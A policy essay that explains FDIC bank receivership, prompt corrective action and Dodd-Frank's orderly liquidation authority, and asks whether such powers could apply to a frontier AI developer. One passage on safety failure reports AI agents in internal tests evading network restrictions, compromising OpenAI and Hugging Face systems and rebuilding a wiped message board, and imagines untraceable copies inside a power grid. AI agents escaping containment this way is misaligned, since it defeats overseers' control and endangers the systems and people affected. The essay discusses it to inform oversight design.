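# Bank-style receivership for a frontier AI developer

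## What is a receivership, and why consider one for an AI developer?

A receivership is a legal process in which an appointed person or agency, the receiver, takes over an institution's assets and powers, usually to wind the institution down or sell it. The best-known receiver in the United States is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that insures bank deposits and takes charge of failed banks. It can remove a bank's managers, run the business temporarily and sell what is left. A 2010 law gave it a similar power over large financial companies that are not banks. No equivalent exists for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether such a power could or should be created for them depends first on why it was created for banks.

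### Why banks fail under their own rules

A bank takes in money that its customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of it out for years. This works as long as few customers want their money on the same day. Once enough of them doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, because those who wait may not be paid in full. Between 1929 and 1933, more than 9,000 US financial institutions suspended operations, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, and Congress created the FDIC in response.

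Ordinary bankruptcy suits a bank badly. When a company files, the law freezes most of its creditors' claims, which gives it time to reorganise or sell its assets in an orderly way. But a bank's creditors include its depositors. Freezing their claims stops businesses that keep their cash there from paying staff, and makes customers of other banks worry about their own money.

Two recent failures show the difference between bankruptcy and receivership. The *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025) describes the bankruptcy of Synapse, a firm that sat between payment apps and their banks. When it filed in 2024, customers lost access to more than $200 million. This was partly due to bad records, since Synapse's ledgers and the banks' actual balances differed by roughly $96 million. Silicon Valley Bank suffered a run in March 2023. *Financial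 Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023) recounts that California's regulator closed the bank on a Friday, and by Monday customers had full access to their deposits at a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC ran until it found a buyer. The speed of the legal process was only part of the reason this worked. The government also guaranteed deposits above the normal insurance limit, and the FDIC estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund $20 billion.

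US law therefore keeps banks out of bankruptcy. Neither a bank nor its creditors can bring the bank before a bankruptcy court, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutory Bankruptcy Alternatives* explains. In Bliss and Kaufman's (2006) comparison of the two systems, corporate bankruptcy can begin only after a default, and the court makes the final decision. With a bank, regulators can act before any default, the FDIC decides, and courts review the decision only afterwards, if at all. Beyond speed, Carpenter and Contino give other reasons for treating banks differently: public money backs insured deposits, banks are central to the economy, and some scholars point to the risk that insiders will abuse a bank they control.

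The oldest argument for seizing a bank first and litigating later is that depositors may rush to withdraw their money. An AI developer has no depositors, so this argument does not carry over on its own. A case for AI receivership needs another reason to act quickly, most likely that software can do harm quickly and that a copied file cannot be recalled.

A conservatorship is a similar takeover, but its stated aim is to preserve the institution and return it to health. A conservator keeps the business running, while a receiver has the power to liquidate it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because conservators and receivers share many legal powers and the FDIC has rarely acted as a conservator. Resolution is a broader term for any handling of a failing financial institution by a public authority outside ordinary bankruptcy, whether that ends in a sale, a bridge bank or a payout to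 depositors.

### What a frontier developer holds

A bank's receiver takes over loans, buildings and records. An AI developer's receiver would take over a stranger set of assets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with which the company registered its shares for public sale in October, gives an unusually clear view of one developer's position.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government might therefore want to hold weights itself, so that it could adapt the model on classified data, on machines cut off from outside networks, and no vendor could withdraw the service. Custody here means actual control over who may copy, run, alter or delete an asset, whoever owns it. Custody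 of weights is hard to secure because a receiver who takes possession of one copy must still find out whether there are others.

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud contracts that a developer uses to train and run its models. Much of it belongs to others. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments, a different measure, at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A receiver would take over contracts and the payments due under them.

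Staff are another problem, because engineers can resign and no legal order can transfer their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never fully write down. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, discusses this problem.

Governance rights are the powers to appoint directors and to vote on a company's main decisions. In many technology firms, these rights are not proportional to economic ownership. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes, and that a nonprofit with 26 per cent of OpenAI appoints its entire board. Anthropic separates the two further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the company's filing creates five classes of common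 stock, only one of which investors can buy. One Class T share will let a trust appoint a majority of the board, and one Class F share, which will belong to a company the founders control, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the firm's economic value, so anyone who held both would control Anthropic while owning almost none of it.

### Ordering, running and owning

A government can reach for these assets with very different degrees of force, and the public debate tends to lump them together as "nationalization".

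The mildest option is to order a company to do something or to stop doing it. The managers keep their jobs and carry out the order. Bank supervisors do most of their work this way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of increasingly strong measures, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to freezing a product, blocking a dividend or withdrawing a licence. The paper's Swiss example shows the weakness of this approach. Switzerland's supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend.

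Taking custody goes further, because the state's appointee replaces the managers, holds the assets and runs the business. Receivership and conservatorship are both forms of custody. Shareholders may keep a claim on whatever is left at the end, but they no longer decide anything.

Owning a company is different again, and it need not bring control. An early finding behind *Soft Nationalization*, an online essay on how Washington might come to control AI labs, is that owning frontier AI and controlling it are separate matters. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts 40 companies in which the US government holds equity. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would claim half of every "systemically important" company in the AI supply chain, from chipmakers to developers. Its goal is to pay every American an annual dividend, according to *Scaling Sovereign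 Wealth* (Wu, 2026). A state could collect that dividend for decades without ever touching a model's weights. It could also take control and leave the economic value with investors, as in Porcaro's scenario, where the government seizes only the two controlling shares at Anthropic.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in 2026, bases its analysis on that separation. In its account, the important questions are who has custody of a frontier system, who has release authority (the power to decide whether and to whom a model becomes available), who controls access, and who has the last word when the parties disagree. Formal seizure is the far end of a continuum. The article expects Washington to move along it in stages, starting with compulsory reporting and testing, then requiring government permission for certain training runs and releases, and later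 adding classified projects and priority access to hardware. In 2026, the government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model without taking anything over, which fits the early part of this path.

The framing is good because it focuses on who can actually do what. But the article's path for the United States goes straight from classified projects to "hard nationalization". Receivership would add the missing step between them, a temporary takeover with a defined purpose that ends with a sale, a closure or a return to private hands.

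### From supervisor to custodian

Central banks are an appealing model for AI oversight because they are expert bodies with powerful tools and some distance from day-to-day politics. The US Federal Reserve conducts monetary policy by buying and selling securities, setting reserve requirements for banks and setting the rate at which it lends to them. These tools were public from the start, whereas control of an AI developer would have to be taken from a private owner.

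An overseer of AI starts out controlling none of the assets it would oversee. The developer keeps the weights on its servers, contracts for the compute and employs the people who understand both. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that different parties hold them, with no structure connecting them. Developers build and decide, while independent evaluators can look and warn but not stop anything. The closer parallel is the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, where it also oversees assets that belong to someone else.

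In a receivership, a supervisor becomes a custodian, and the same agency may hold both roles. The FDIC and a state regulator shared supervision of Signature Bank in New York until 12 March 2023, when the state regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC, which had been examining the bank's books, now had possession of them. The FDIC describes a receiver's first task as taking custody of the premises and all the records, loans and other assets. Ordinary bank supervision of the failed institution ends at that point, whereas an institution in conservatorship stays under its usual regulator.

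The best reason to put an AI developer into receivership, rather than just order it to stop, is that an order depends on someone inside the company who is able and willing to carry it out. If the managers refuse, have lost track of what their systems are doing, or can no longer pay the people who know, an order achieves little. An order to stop is also poorly suited to a service that others rely on. A hospital using a developer's model needs the model to keep working, and a supervisor who can only halt things cannot ensure that.

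### Three grounds for a takeover

A takeover power needs a trigger, which is the finding an authority must make before it may use the power. For an AI developer, people have had at least three kinds of failure in mind, and some would be much easier for an outsider to recognise than others.

A developer fails financially when it cannot pay its debts. Suppose a company has signed for ten years of data-centre capacity when a rival starts giving away a model nearly as good. Revenue halves, lenders stop lending, and the cloud provider threatens to switch off the machines. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the weights would be among the most saleable assets, and the creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, think a collapse is a real possibility, since frontier models are expensive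 to train and lose their value within months. They propose permanent public ownership, a much bigger step than receivership. It is not clear that the danger is close, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads its filing as showing $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its compute commitments, however, are about six times its cash on hand.

In a safety failure, the developer's systems are causing grave harm or are about to. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers noticed odd traffic in May but did not grasp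 its significance until July. The incident ended without anyone seizing the company. In a worse version, the agents would be inside a power grid's control network, the executives would keep restarting them because a competitor was weeks behind, and when a stop order finally arrived, the engineers would be unable to say which copies were still running.

A control failure occurs when insiders use the developer's AI systems to gain illegitimate power. For example, two founders with a majority of the votes might use a model far ahead of anything on the market to break into legislators' private messages, then use what it finds as leverage. If a director objected, the founders could use their votes to replace the director. This is the most speculative of the three grounds. Insider abuse at banks is a loose parallel, but an insider who loots a bank tends to leave a shortfall that examiners can measure.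 The founders' company might be highly profitable, and a safety failure could just as easily occur at a firm with plenty of money. Both grounds would therefore need a trigger that does not depend on the balance sheet.

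## How does the government take over a failing bank?

The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title lists thirteen grounds for putting an insured bank into receivership or conservatorship, and a solvent bank could meet several of them. These include hiding its records, refusing to show them to an examiner, wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, and being convicted of money laundering. Consent from the bank's board or shareholders is another ground.

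Most of the other grounds are financial, such as when the bank owes more than its assets are worth or will probably be unable to pay depositors who ask for their cash. The broadest ground is an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business", which leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement.

Refusing an inspection is probably the most useful of these grounds to copy for AI developers, because an outsider doesn't need to understand a company's models to establish that it turned an examiner away. But this only works if examiners have a right to inspect, as bank examiners have long had.

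### Who appoints the receiver

A bank cannot open without a charter, which is a government licence to operate as a bank. National banks get theirs from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, and state banks get theirs from a state regulator. The same authority normally closes the bank if it fails. When the OCC puts a national bank into liquidation, it must name the FDIC as receiver, and the FDIC must accept. A state regulator can offer the FDIC the role of receiver, and the FDIC can turn it down.

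Congress did not want to rely on the chartering authority alone, so in 1991 it allowed the FDIC to appoint itself receiver if one of the thirteen grounds exists and a takeover would reduce the loss to its insurance fund. The FDIC must consult the bank's other regulators first, but it does not need their agreement. A bank that objects to the appointment has 30 days to sue, and the court must either dismiss the case or remove the receiver. Directors have less reason to resist because they are not liable to shareholders or creditors for consenting in good faith.

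### How falling capital forces regulators to act

Regulators often have reasons to delay closing a failing bank. The bank might recover, its managers insist that it will, and closing it would be unpopular. Prompt corrective action, a set of rules Congress passed in 1991, removes much of regulators' freedom to wait.

The rules are based on a bank's capital, or equity, which is the value of its assets minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. The U.S. Code names five categories, from well capitalised down to critically undercapitalised, and leaves most of the thresholds to regulators. Regulators use several measures, some of which give more weight to riskier assets. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets. On that measure, a bank needs 5 per cent to be well capitalised and 4 per cent to be adequately capitalised.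 Below 4 per cent it is undercapitalised, and below 3 per cent it is significantly undercapitalised. A bank is critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity (capital without assets such as goodwill) is 2 per cent of total assets or less. Regulators could set this last threshold somewhat higher, but not lower.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of loans and securities and owes $940 million, which leaves $60 million of capital, all of it tangible. Its borrowers start to default. Each loss reduces assets and capital by the same amount, while the debts stay at $940 million.

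| Total losses ($m) | Assets ($m) | Capital ($m) | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 15 | 985 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 25 | 975 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 35 | 965 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 43 | 957 | 17 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

The first $15 million of losses changes little. Like any bank, this one cannot pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Once losses reach $25 million, it must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally cannot grow, open branches or enter new lines of business. Any parent company must guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets.

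At $35 million, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure. It can order the bank to sell new shares, give up a risky activity, or dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalised. To get the job back, a dismissed executive has to prove that they would materially strengthen the bank. The bank now also needs the regulator's written approval to pay bonuses to senior executives.

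At $43 million, the regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. It can take some other action only if it documents why that would work better, gets the FDIC's agreement, and makes the case again every 90 days. If the bank is still in the bottom category after about a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are recovering.

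Switzerland's supervisor never used its strongest powers against Credit Suisse, and prompt corrective action is meant to prevent that kind of hesitation. It is hard to copy for AI because it depends on measuring a bank's capital. Banks and regulators broadly agree on how to do that, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. The bank rules do leave some room for judgement. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition can apply the restrictions of the next category down, even if the bank's capital is adequate. An AI version could use the same approach for its early steps, but in the bank rules, compulsory receivership in the lowest category still depends on the capital measure.

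### Selling the bank before closing it

Much of a takeover happens before the public knows about it. When a bank is running out of capital, the process usually takes 90 days or less, according to the FDIC's handbook. It begins when the chartering authority warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. FDIC staff visit the bank, collect its records and meet its board, and outside specialists estimate how much its assets would sell for. The FDIC then approaches healthy banks in confidence. Those that sign a confidentiality agreement can study the failing bank's loans, deposits and contracts in a secure online data room.

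Interested banks submit sealed bids, ideally a week or two before the closing date. The FDIC must choose whichever option, including liquidation, costs its insurance fund the least. The winner signs the contract while the failing bank is still open. If the failing bank finds new capital in the meantime, the FDIC ends the process.

The final closure can therefore make the takeover look much faster than it was. According to the handbook, the timetable is far shorter when a bank runs out of cash rather than capital, because depositors will not wait for an auction. The FDIC may then have to take over the bank before finding a buyer.

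### What the receiver can do

When the FDIC is appointed receiver, it automatically acquires all the rights and powers of the bank, and those of the shareholders, directors and officers in relation to the bank. Shareholders don't get a vote. A similar clause for AI developers would deal with unusual share structures in one step. At Anthropic, for example, the power to appoint directors would pass to the receiver, no matter who held the special shares.

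The FDIC removes the board and the executives who contributed to the failure. Other staff matter more in the first few days, and FDIC teams work with them to bring the accounts up to date. As receiver, the FDIC can use the bank's employees and hire private contractors to manage or sell assets.

The receiver can also transfer any asset or debt without the consent of the other party to the contract. A borrower, for example, cannot object that the loan agreement was with a different bank. The main check is that a transfer to another existing bank needs approval from that bank's federal regulator.

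The receiver can choose which of the bank's contracts to keep, and it can enforce a contract even if it allows the other party to leave when the bank becomes insolvent. Most counterparties cannot end a contract or take possession of the bank's property without the receiver's consent for the first 90 days, or without a conservator's consent for the first 45. For certain financial contracts, such as swaps, the other party has to wait only until 5 p.m. on the next business day, unless the receiver has transferred the contract by then.

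If a contract is burdensome, the receiver can repudiate it, which means ending it and paying limited damages. It must decide within a reasonable time, generally 180 days. The damages cover direct losses but not lost profits. A landlord can claim the rent due up to the repudiation, but not the rent for the rest of the lease. This power would be valuable to anyone running an AI developer with years left on its data-centre leases, but it would also shift very large losses onto the companies that built the data centres.

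When no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank. The OCC grants the charter, the FDIC appoints a board of five to ten people, and the new bank needs no capital. The receiver chooses which assets and debts to transfer to it. A bridge bank can last two years, and the FDIC can grant up to three one-year extensions. This is bank law's closest model for keeping an AI service running for hospitals and other users while someone decides what to do with the company.

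The law also sets the order in which creditors get paid. The receiver covers its own expenses first, then pays depositors, then general creditors such as suppliers. Subordinated lenders, who accepted lower priority when they made their loans, are paid next, and shareholders are paid last. Lenders with collateral can recover what they are owed from it, up to its value.

Suppose the $940 million owed by the bank in the earlier example consists of $700 million in insured deposits, $150 million in uninsured deposits, $70 million owed to general creditors and $20 million in subordinated loans. The assets are worth $957 million on the books, but the receiver can sell them for only $840 million and spends $10 million doing so. That leaves $830 million to cover $850 million of deposits, or about 98 cents on the dollar. The FDIC has already paid the insured depositors in full and takes over their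 claims, so it loses about $16.5 million. The uninsured depositors lose about $3.5 million. The general creditors, subordinated lenders and shareholders get nothing, even though the bank had $17 million of capital on paper when it closed.

Creditors have at least 90 days to file their claims, and the receiver then has 180 days to decide on each one. A creditor who disagrees can usually take the claim to court within 60 days. Constitutional challenges aside, the statute bars courts from acting to "restrain or affect" the receiver's powers unless the FDIC asks or the statute itself provides for it. So a creditor may eventually win money but cannot get an injunction to stop a sale. The FDIC is liable to any creditor for at most what that creditor would have received in a liquidation.

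No other federal or state agency can direct the receiver. The main constraint on it is its statutory purpose. When selling assets, it must seek the highest value, minimise losses and treat bidders fairly. It may not sell to former directors or officers who played a material part in transactions that caused the bank substantial losses. These rules are sensible for loans and buildings, but a duty to get the best price for model weights could mean selling them to a buyer who should not have them. A receiver for an AI developer would need a different statutory purpose that puts safety ahead of price, and the law would need to bar many more people from buying.

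### Silicon Valley Bank, day by day

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Many of its customers were technology companies with balances far above the $250,000 insurance limit, so they had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried. The bank failed too fast for prompt corrective action to have any real effect.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank told the FDIC about the run that evening, and regulators worked through the night on a plan, according to S&P Global. They expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, as Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023) reports. The two days of withdrawals would have equaled about two-thirds of the bank's assets, most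 of which were loans and bonds it could not turn into cash overnight.

California's regulator closed the bank on Friday 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC's first plan protected only insured deposits in full. Customers with deposits above the insured limit would get part of their money within a week and a claim for the rest, which might have left companies unable to pay their staff. The FDIC looked for an acceptable buyer over the weekend but did not find one. On Sunday, Signature Bank in New York failed too.

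The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its fund the least, which would have prevented it from paying uninsured depositors in full. An exception exists for systemic risk, meaning a danger to the wider financial system. The FDIC's board must recommend the exception, the Federal Reserve's board must agree in writing, and the Treasury secretary must make the final decision after consulting the president (FDIC, 2025). Officials had completed these steps for both banks by Sunday evening, and Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank opened on Monday 13 March. The exception did not protect the bank's shareholders, and its senior managers had lost their jobs.

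The bridge bank kept payments moving, but it was losing customers. Its deposits had fallen from about $119 billion to about $56 billion by 26 March, when First Citizens Bank agreed to buy much of the business. First Citizens bought $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion, and the FDIC kept roughly $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later. The FDIC speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) compares bridge banks to a "melting ice cube" because they tend to lose value for as long as they exist. An AI developer in receivership would have the same problem with its engineers, who can leave about as easily as depositors can.

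Estimates of the cost have changed as the FDIC has sold assets. In March 2024, the FDIC estimated the combined loss for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. By September 2025, the estimate for that part of the loss had fallen to about $16.7 billion, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025). The law requires the FDIC to recover that money through a special charge on the banking industry. An AI receiver could not assume that anyone would cover losses on that scale.

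### What has to be ready beforehand

The FDIC could act this quickly because much of the preparation was already done. An AI receiver with the same legal powers but none of that preparation would probably carry out a much slower and messier takeover.

Part of the preparation is legal. A bank accepts that the government can close it in exchange for a charter and deposit insurance, and customers trust an insured bank with their money. The bank may dispute whether it met one of the grounds for closure, but everyone has known for years that the power exists and who holds it. AI developers are ordinary companies that have made no such bargain. Congress could impose one as a condition of training or selling the most capable models, but it would need to do so well before a crisis.

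The government also knows a lot about a bank before it fails. Examiners have been reading its books, and the law requires its federal regulator to give all supervisory records to the receiver. Large banks also file resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how to wind them down. In April 2025, the FDIC began asking large insured banks to focus their plans on the information needed to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026). In the FDIC speech, the agency said it had dropped long analyses of hypothetical failures and kept the emphasis on whether a bank can set up a data room quickly. Anyone designing a living will for an AI developer would face the same choice. An accurate list of where every copy of the weights is stored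 would be more useful to a receiver than long analyses of how the developer might fail.

The FDIC needs cash as soon as a bank fails. Its insurance fund comes mainly from premiums that banks pay every quarter, so it does not have to ask Congress for an appropriation. But the 2023 failures required more cash than the FDIC had ready, so the receiverships borrowed from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate and took nearly nine months to repay the loans in full. The FDIC also raised cash against the failed banks' assets through the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, but the first deal came six months after the failures. The FDIC has since been working on a way to do this faster.

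The FDIC also keeps staff who know how to close a bank, although events in 2023 exposed weaknesses there too. The computer model it used to compare bids needed so much manual work that processing them often took days, whereas a new model takes hours. The agency is also training employees from other divisions to help when a large bank fails or when many fail at once. Practice at closing an institution is hard to get without real failures. The FDIC has closed banks for more than 90 years, but an AI receiver might face its first case with no staff who had ever done the job.

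Finally, a quick sale needs buyers. The United States has thousands of banks, and a healthy one can usually take over a small failed bank's accounts and branches easily. Large failures are harder because few institutions can absorb a bank with $200 billion in assets at short notice, though Signature's bridge bank did attract five bids from four parties. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, considers the current rules on who may bid "too restrictive when it comes to large failures", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). The FDIC has published eleven sample documents so that bidders can study the terms in advance, and it planned to begin a trial in January 2026 that approves some non-bank investors before a bank fails.

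A failed frontier AI developer would have far fewer potential buyers than a failed bank. The companies with enough chips and expertise to take it over are mostly its direct competitors and the cloud firms that supply it. A weekend sale might keep the service running, but it would also give a company that already controlled much of the most capable AI control of even more.

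## How does the Dodd-Frank power reach companies that are not banks?

The FDIC's power to seize banks was of little use in some of the worst failures of 2008, because the firms had no bank charter. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were securities firms, and American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with almost $1 trillion in assets and customers in 140 countries. The government could leave such a firm to ordinary bankruptcy or rescue it with public money, and in 2008 it tried both.

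Lehman went bankrupt in September. Bankruptcy usually freezes creditors' claims, but the freeze does not cover derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) or some other financial contracts. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, Lehman's trading partners ended their contracts and sold the collateral at once, which destroyed value and spread losses to other firms.

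The government chose to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026) recounts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion in March 2008. AIG later got up to $37.8 billion in cash through one programme and $40 billion in new capital. AIG repaid the money with interest, but the rescues caused lasting public anger because taxpayers had carried the risk for companies whose shareholders had kept the profits in good years.

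Title II of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act created the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the FDIC act as receiver for a failing financial company that is not a bank. Senator Chris Dodd promised that managers would lose their jobs, creditors and shareholders would take the losses, and taxpayers would pay nothing. The Act also made rescues harder by barring the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power for a single firm and requiring it to get the Treasury secretary's approval for a wider lending programme.

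### From recommendation to takeover

A failing financial company still normally goes through bankruptcy. Title II applies only when officials conclude that bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, and three bodies usually have to agree.

The Federal Reserve's board and the FDIC's board vote first. Each needs a two-thirds majority of the members then serving, so vacancies reduce the number of votes required. For a securities firm such as Lehman, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurance group such as AIG, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. State regulators still keep control of the insurance companies themselves, but the FDIC can start the state court case if a regulator has not done so within 60 days.

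The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section requires the secretary to find that:

- the company is in default or in danger of default;
- its failure, if left to ordinary law, would seriously harm US financial stability;
- no viable private alternative would prevent the default;
- the effect on creditors, shareholders and trading partners is appropriate given the benefit to financial stability;
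- a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness;
- a federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that is subject to such an order;
- the company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

"In danger of default" has a purely financial meaning. A company qualifies if it is in bankruptcy or about to be, if losses will wipe out nearly all its capital, if it owes more than it owns, or if it cannot pay its debts on time. It is enough for any of these to be likely, so the secretary doesn't have to wait for a missed payment.

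The condition about private alternatives can rule out a takeover even when the danger is real. In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, which officials thought would damage the wider market. After talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms put in $3.625 billion and took 90 per cent of the fund. A similar offer today would probably prevent the secretary from using Title II.

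If the company's board consents, the secretary appoints the FDIC immediately. If the board refuses, the secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Federal law requires the petition to be kept under seal because news of it could start a run. Anyone who recklessly reveals it faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The company gets notice and can oppose the takeover at a confidential hearing.

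The judge may review only whether the company is in default or in danger of default, and whether it is a financial company. The judge can reject the secretary's findings on these points only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", so a reasonable finding stands even if the judge disagrees with it. The judge cannot review whether the company's failure would harm the financial system, which is the main justification for using the power.

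The court has 24 hours to rule on the petition. If the secretary files at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the judge has not ruled by 6 p.m. on Saturday, the petition is granted automatically and the FDIC takes over. If the judge rejects the petition in time, the secretary can amend it and file again at once.

The board can appeal within 30 days, even though the receiver now holds the board's other powers. But the appeal covers the same two questions, and no court can pause the takeover during the appeal, so the FDIC could sell much of the business before the appeals court rules.

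Most of the other checks also come after the appointment. The secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours. The FDIC must report to Congress within 60 days, publish that report and update it at least quarterly. Government auditors review the decision, and inspectors general examine the receivership every six months.

### What the receiver must do, and who pays

Title II gives the FDIC, as receiver, much the same powers as it has over a failed bank, but less choice about the outcome. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on taxpayer funding*, every company put into a Title II receivership must be liquidated. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, the FDIC must act for the sake of financial stability and not to preserve the company. It must remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure, and it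 may not become a shareholder.

Liquidation here means that the legal company ceases to exist and its shareholders lose control. The business can survive under a new owner, or for up to five years in a bridge company that the FDIC sets up. The receivership lasts three years, with two possible one-year extensions and further time only to finish lawsuits.

The FDIC can also recover pay from current and former senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure. It can recover pay from the previous two years, or from any period in a case of fraud. Pay includes salary, bonuses and any profit from selling the company's shares.

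The money comes from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which has no standing source of income, so once appointed, the FDIC borrows from the Treasury at a rate above the government's own cost of borrowing. The U.S. Code limits the loan to 10 per cent of the company's total assets for the first 30 days. After that, the limit is 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, and the FDIC must first agree a repayment plan with the Treasury.

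The FDIC generally has five years to repay, and by law taxpayers bear no losses. The FDIC first uses the proceeds from the failed company. If they fall short, it recovers money from creditors who received more than a liquidation would have given them, and then charges financial companies with $50 billion or more in assets.

### Living wills and the single point of entry

Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest financial groups to file living wills. Each plan must explain how the group could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without harming the financial system. The requirement originally applied to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The requirement also covers other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises.

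A plan lists the group's subsidiaries, debts, main trading partners and collateral. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC decide the plan is not credible, they can demand more capital or restrict the group's growth, and eventually force it to sell parts of the business. Zhang cites an early government study in which firms spent between 55,000 and about one million working hours a year on their plans, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million.

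Large financial groups can contain thousands of legal entities in many countries, and putting each one through its own insolvency would be chaotic. The FDIC therefore prefers a method called single point of entry, in which only the parent company enters receivership and its subsidiaries keep operating under a bridge company. The largest US banking groups use the same approach in their living wills.

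Suppose a parent company has raised $20 billion from shareholders and $30 billion from bondholders. It has invested $30 billion in a lending company and $20 billion in a securities broker, and it has no other business. The lending company then loses $25 billion. It is still solvent, with $5 billion of capital left, but the parent's two investments are now worth $25 billion, less than the $30 billion the parent owes its bondholders.

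The FDIC becomes receiver of the parent and transfers both subsidiaries to a bridge company. The shareholders and bondholders have claims on the receivership, not on the bridge company, so the bridge company starts with $25 billion of investments and no debt. On Monday, the broker's customers can trade as usual. The lending company may still be short of cash if its own lenders are nervous. If the whole group had $400 billion of assets in its latest accounts, the FDIC could borrow up to $40 billion from the Treasury in the first 30 days and lend it on.

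If the subsidiaries repay that loan and the FDIC sells the bridge company for $25 billion after spending $1 billion on the process, the bondholders get $24 billion, or 80 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. The method works here because the parent's investors can absorb the whole loss. If the lending company had lost $35 billion, it would have been insolvent itself, and its creditors would have had good reason to withdraw their funding.

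### Why nobody has used the power

The FDIC has never used its Title II authority in the sixteen years since Congress created it. Zhang thinks this shows two flaws in the design. The first is that a receivership deals with one firm at a time, which works if the trouble is confined to that firm but does little to calm a panic across the system. The measures that restored confidence in 2008 and in March 2023 supported whole markets.

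The second flaw is that officials are afraid to try an untested tool when a mistake could cause a recession. They also rarely know at the start what kind of crisis they face. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank looked like a special case, because more than 90 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. But rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank, and within days depositors were leaving other banks too. Wealthy investors publicly demanded a rescue. Officials protected depositors at the failed banks and opened an emergency lending programme for the rest.

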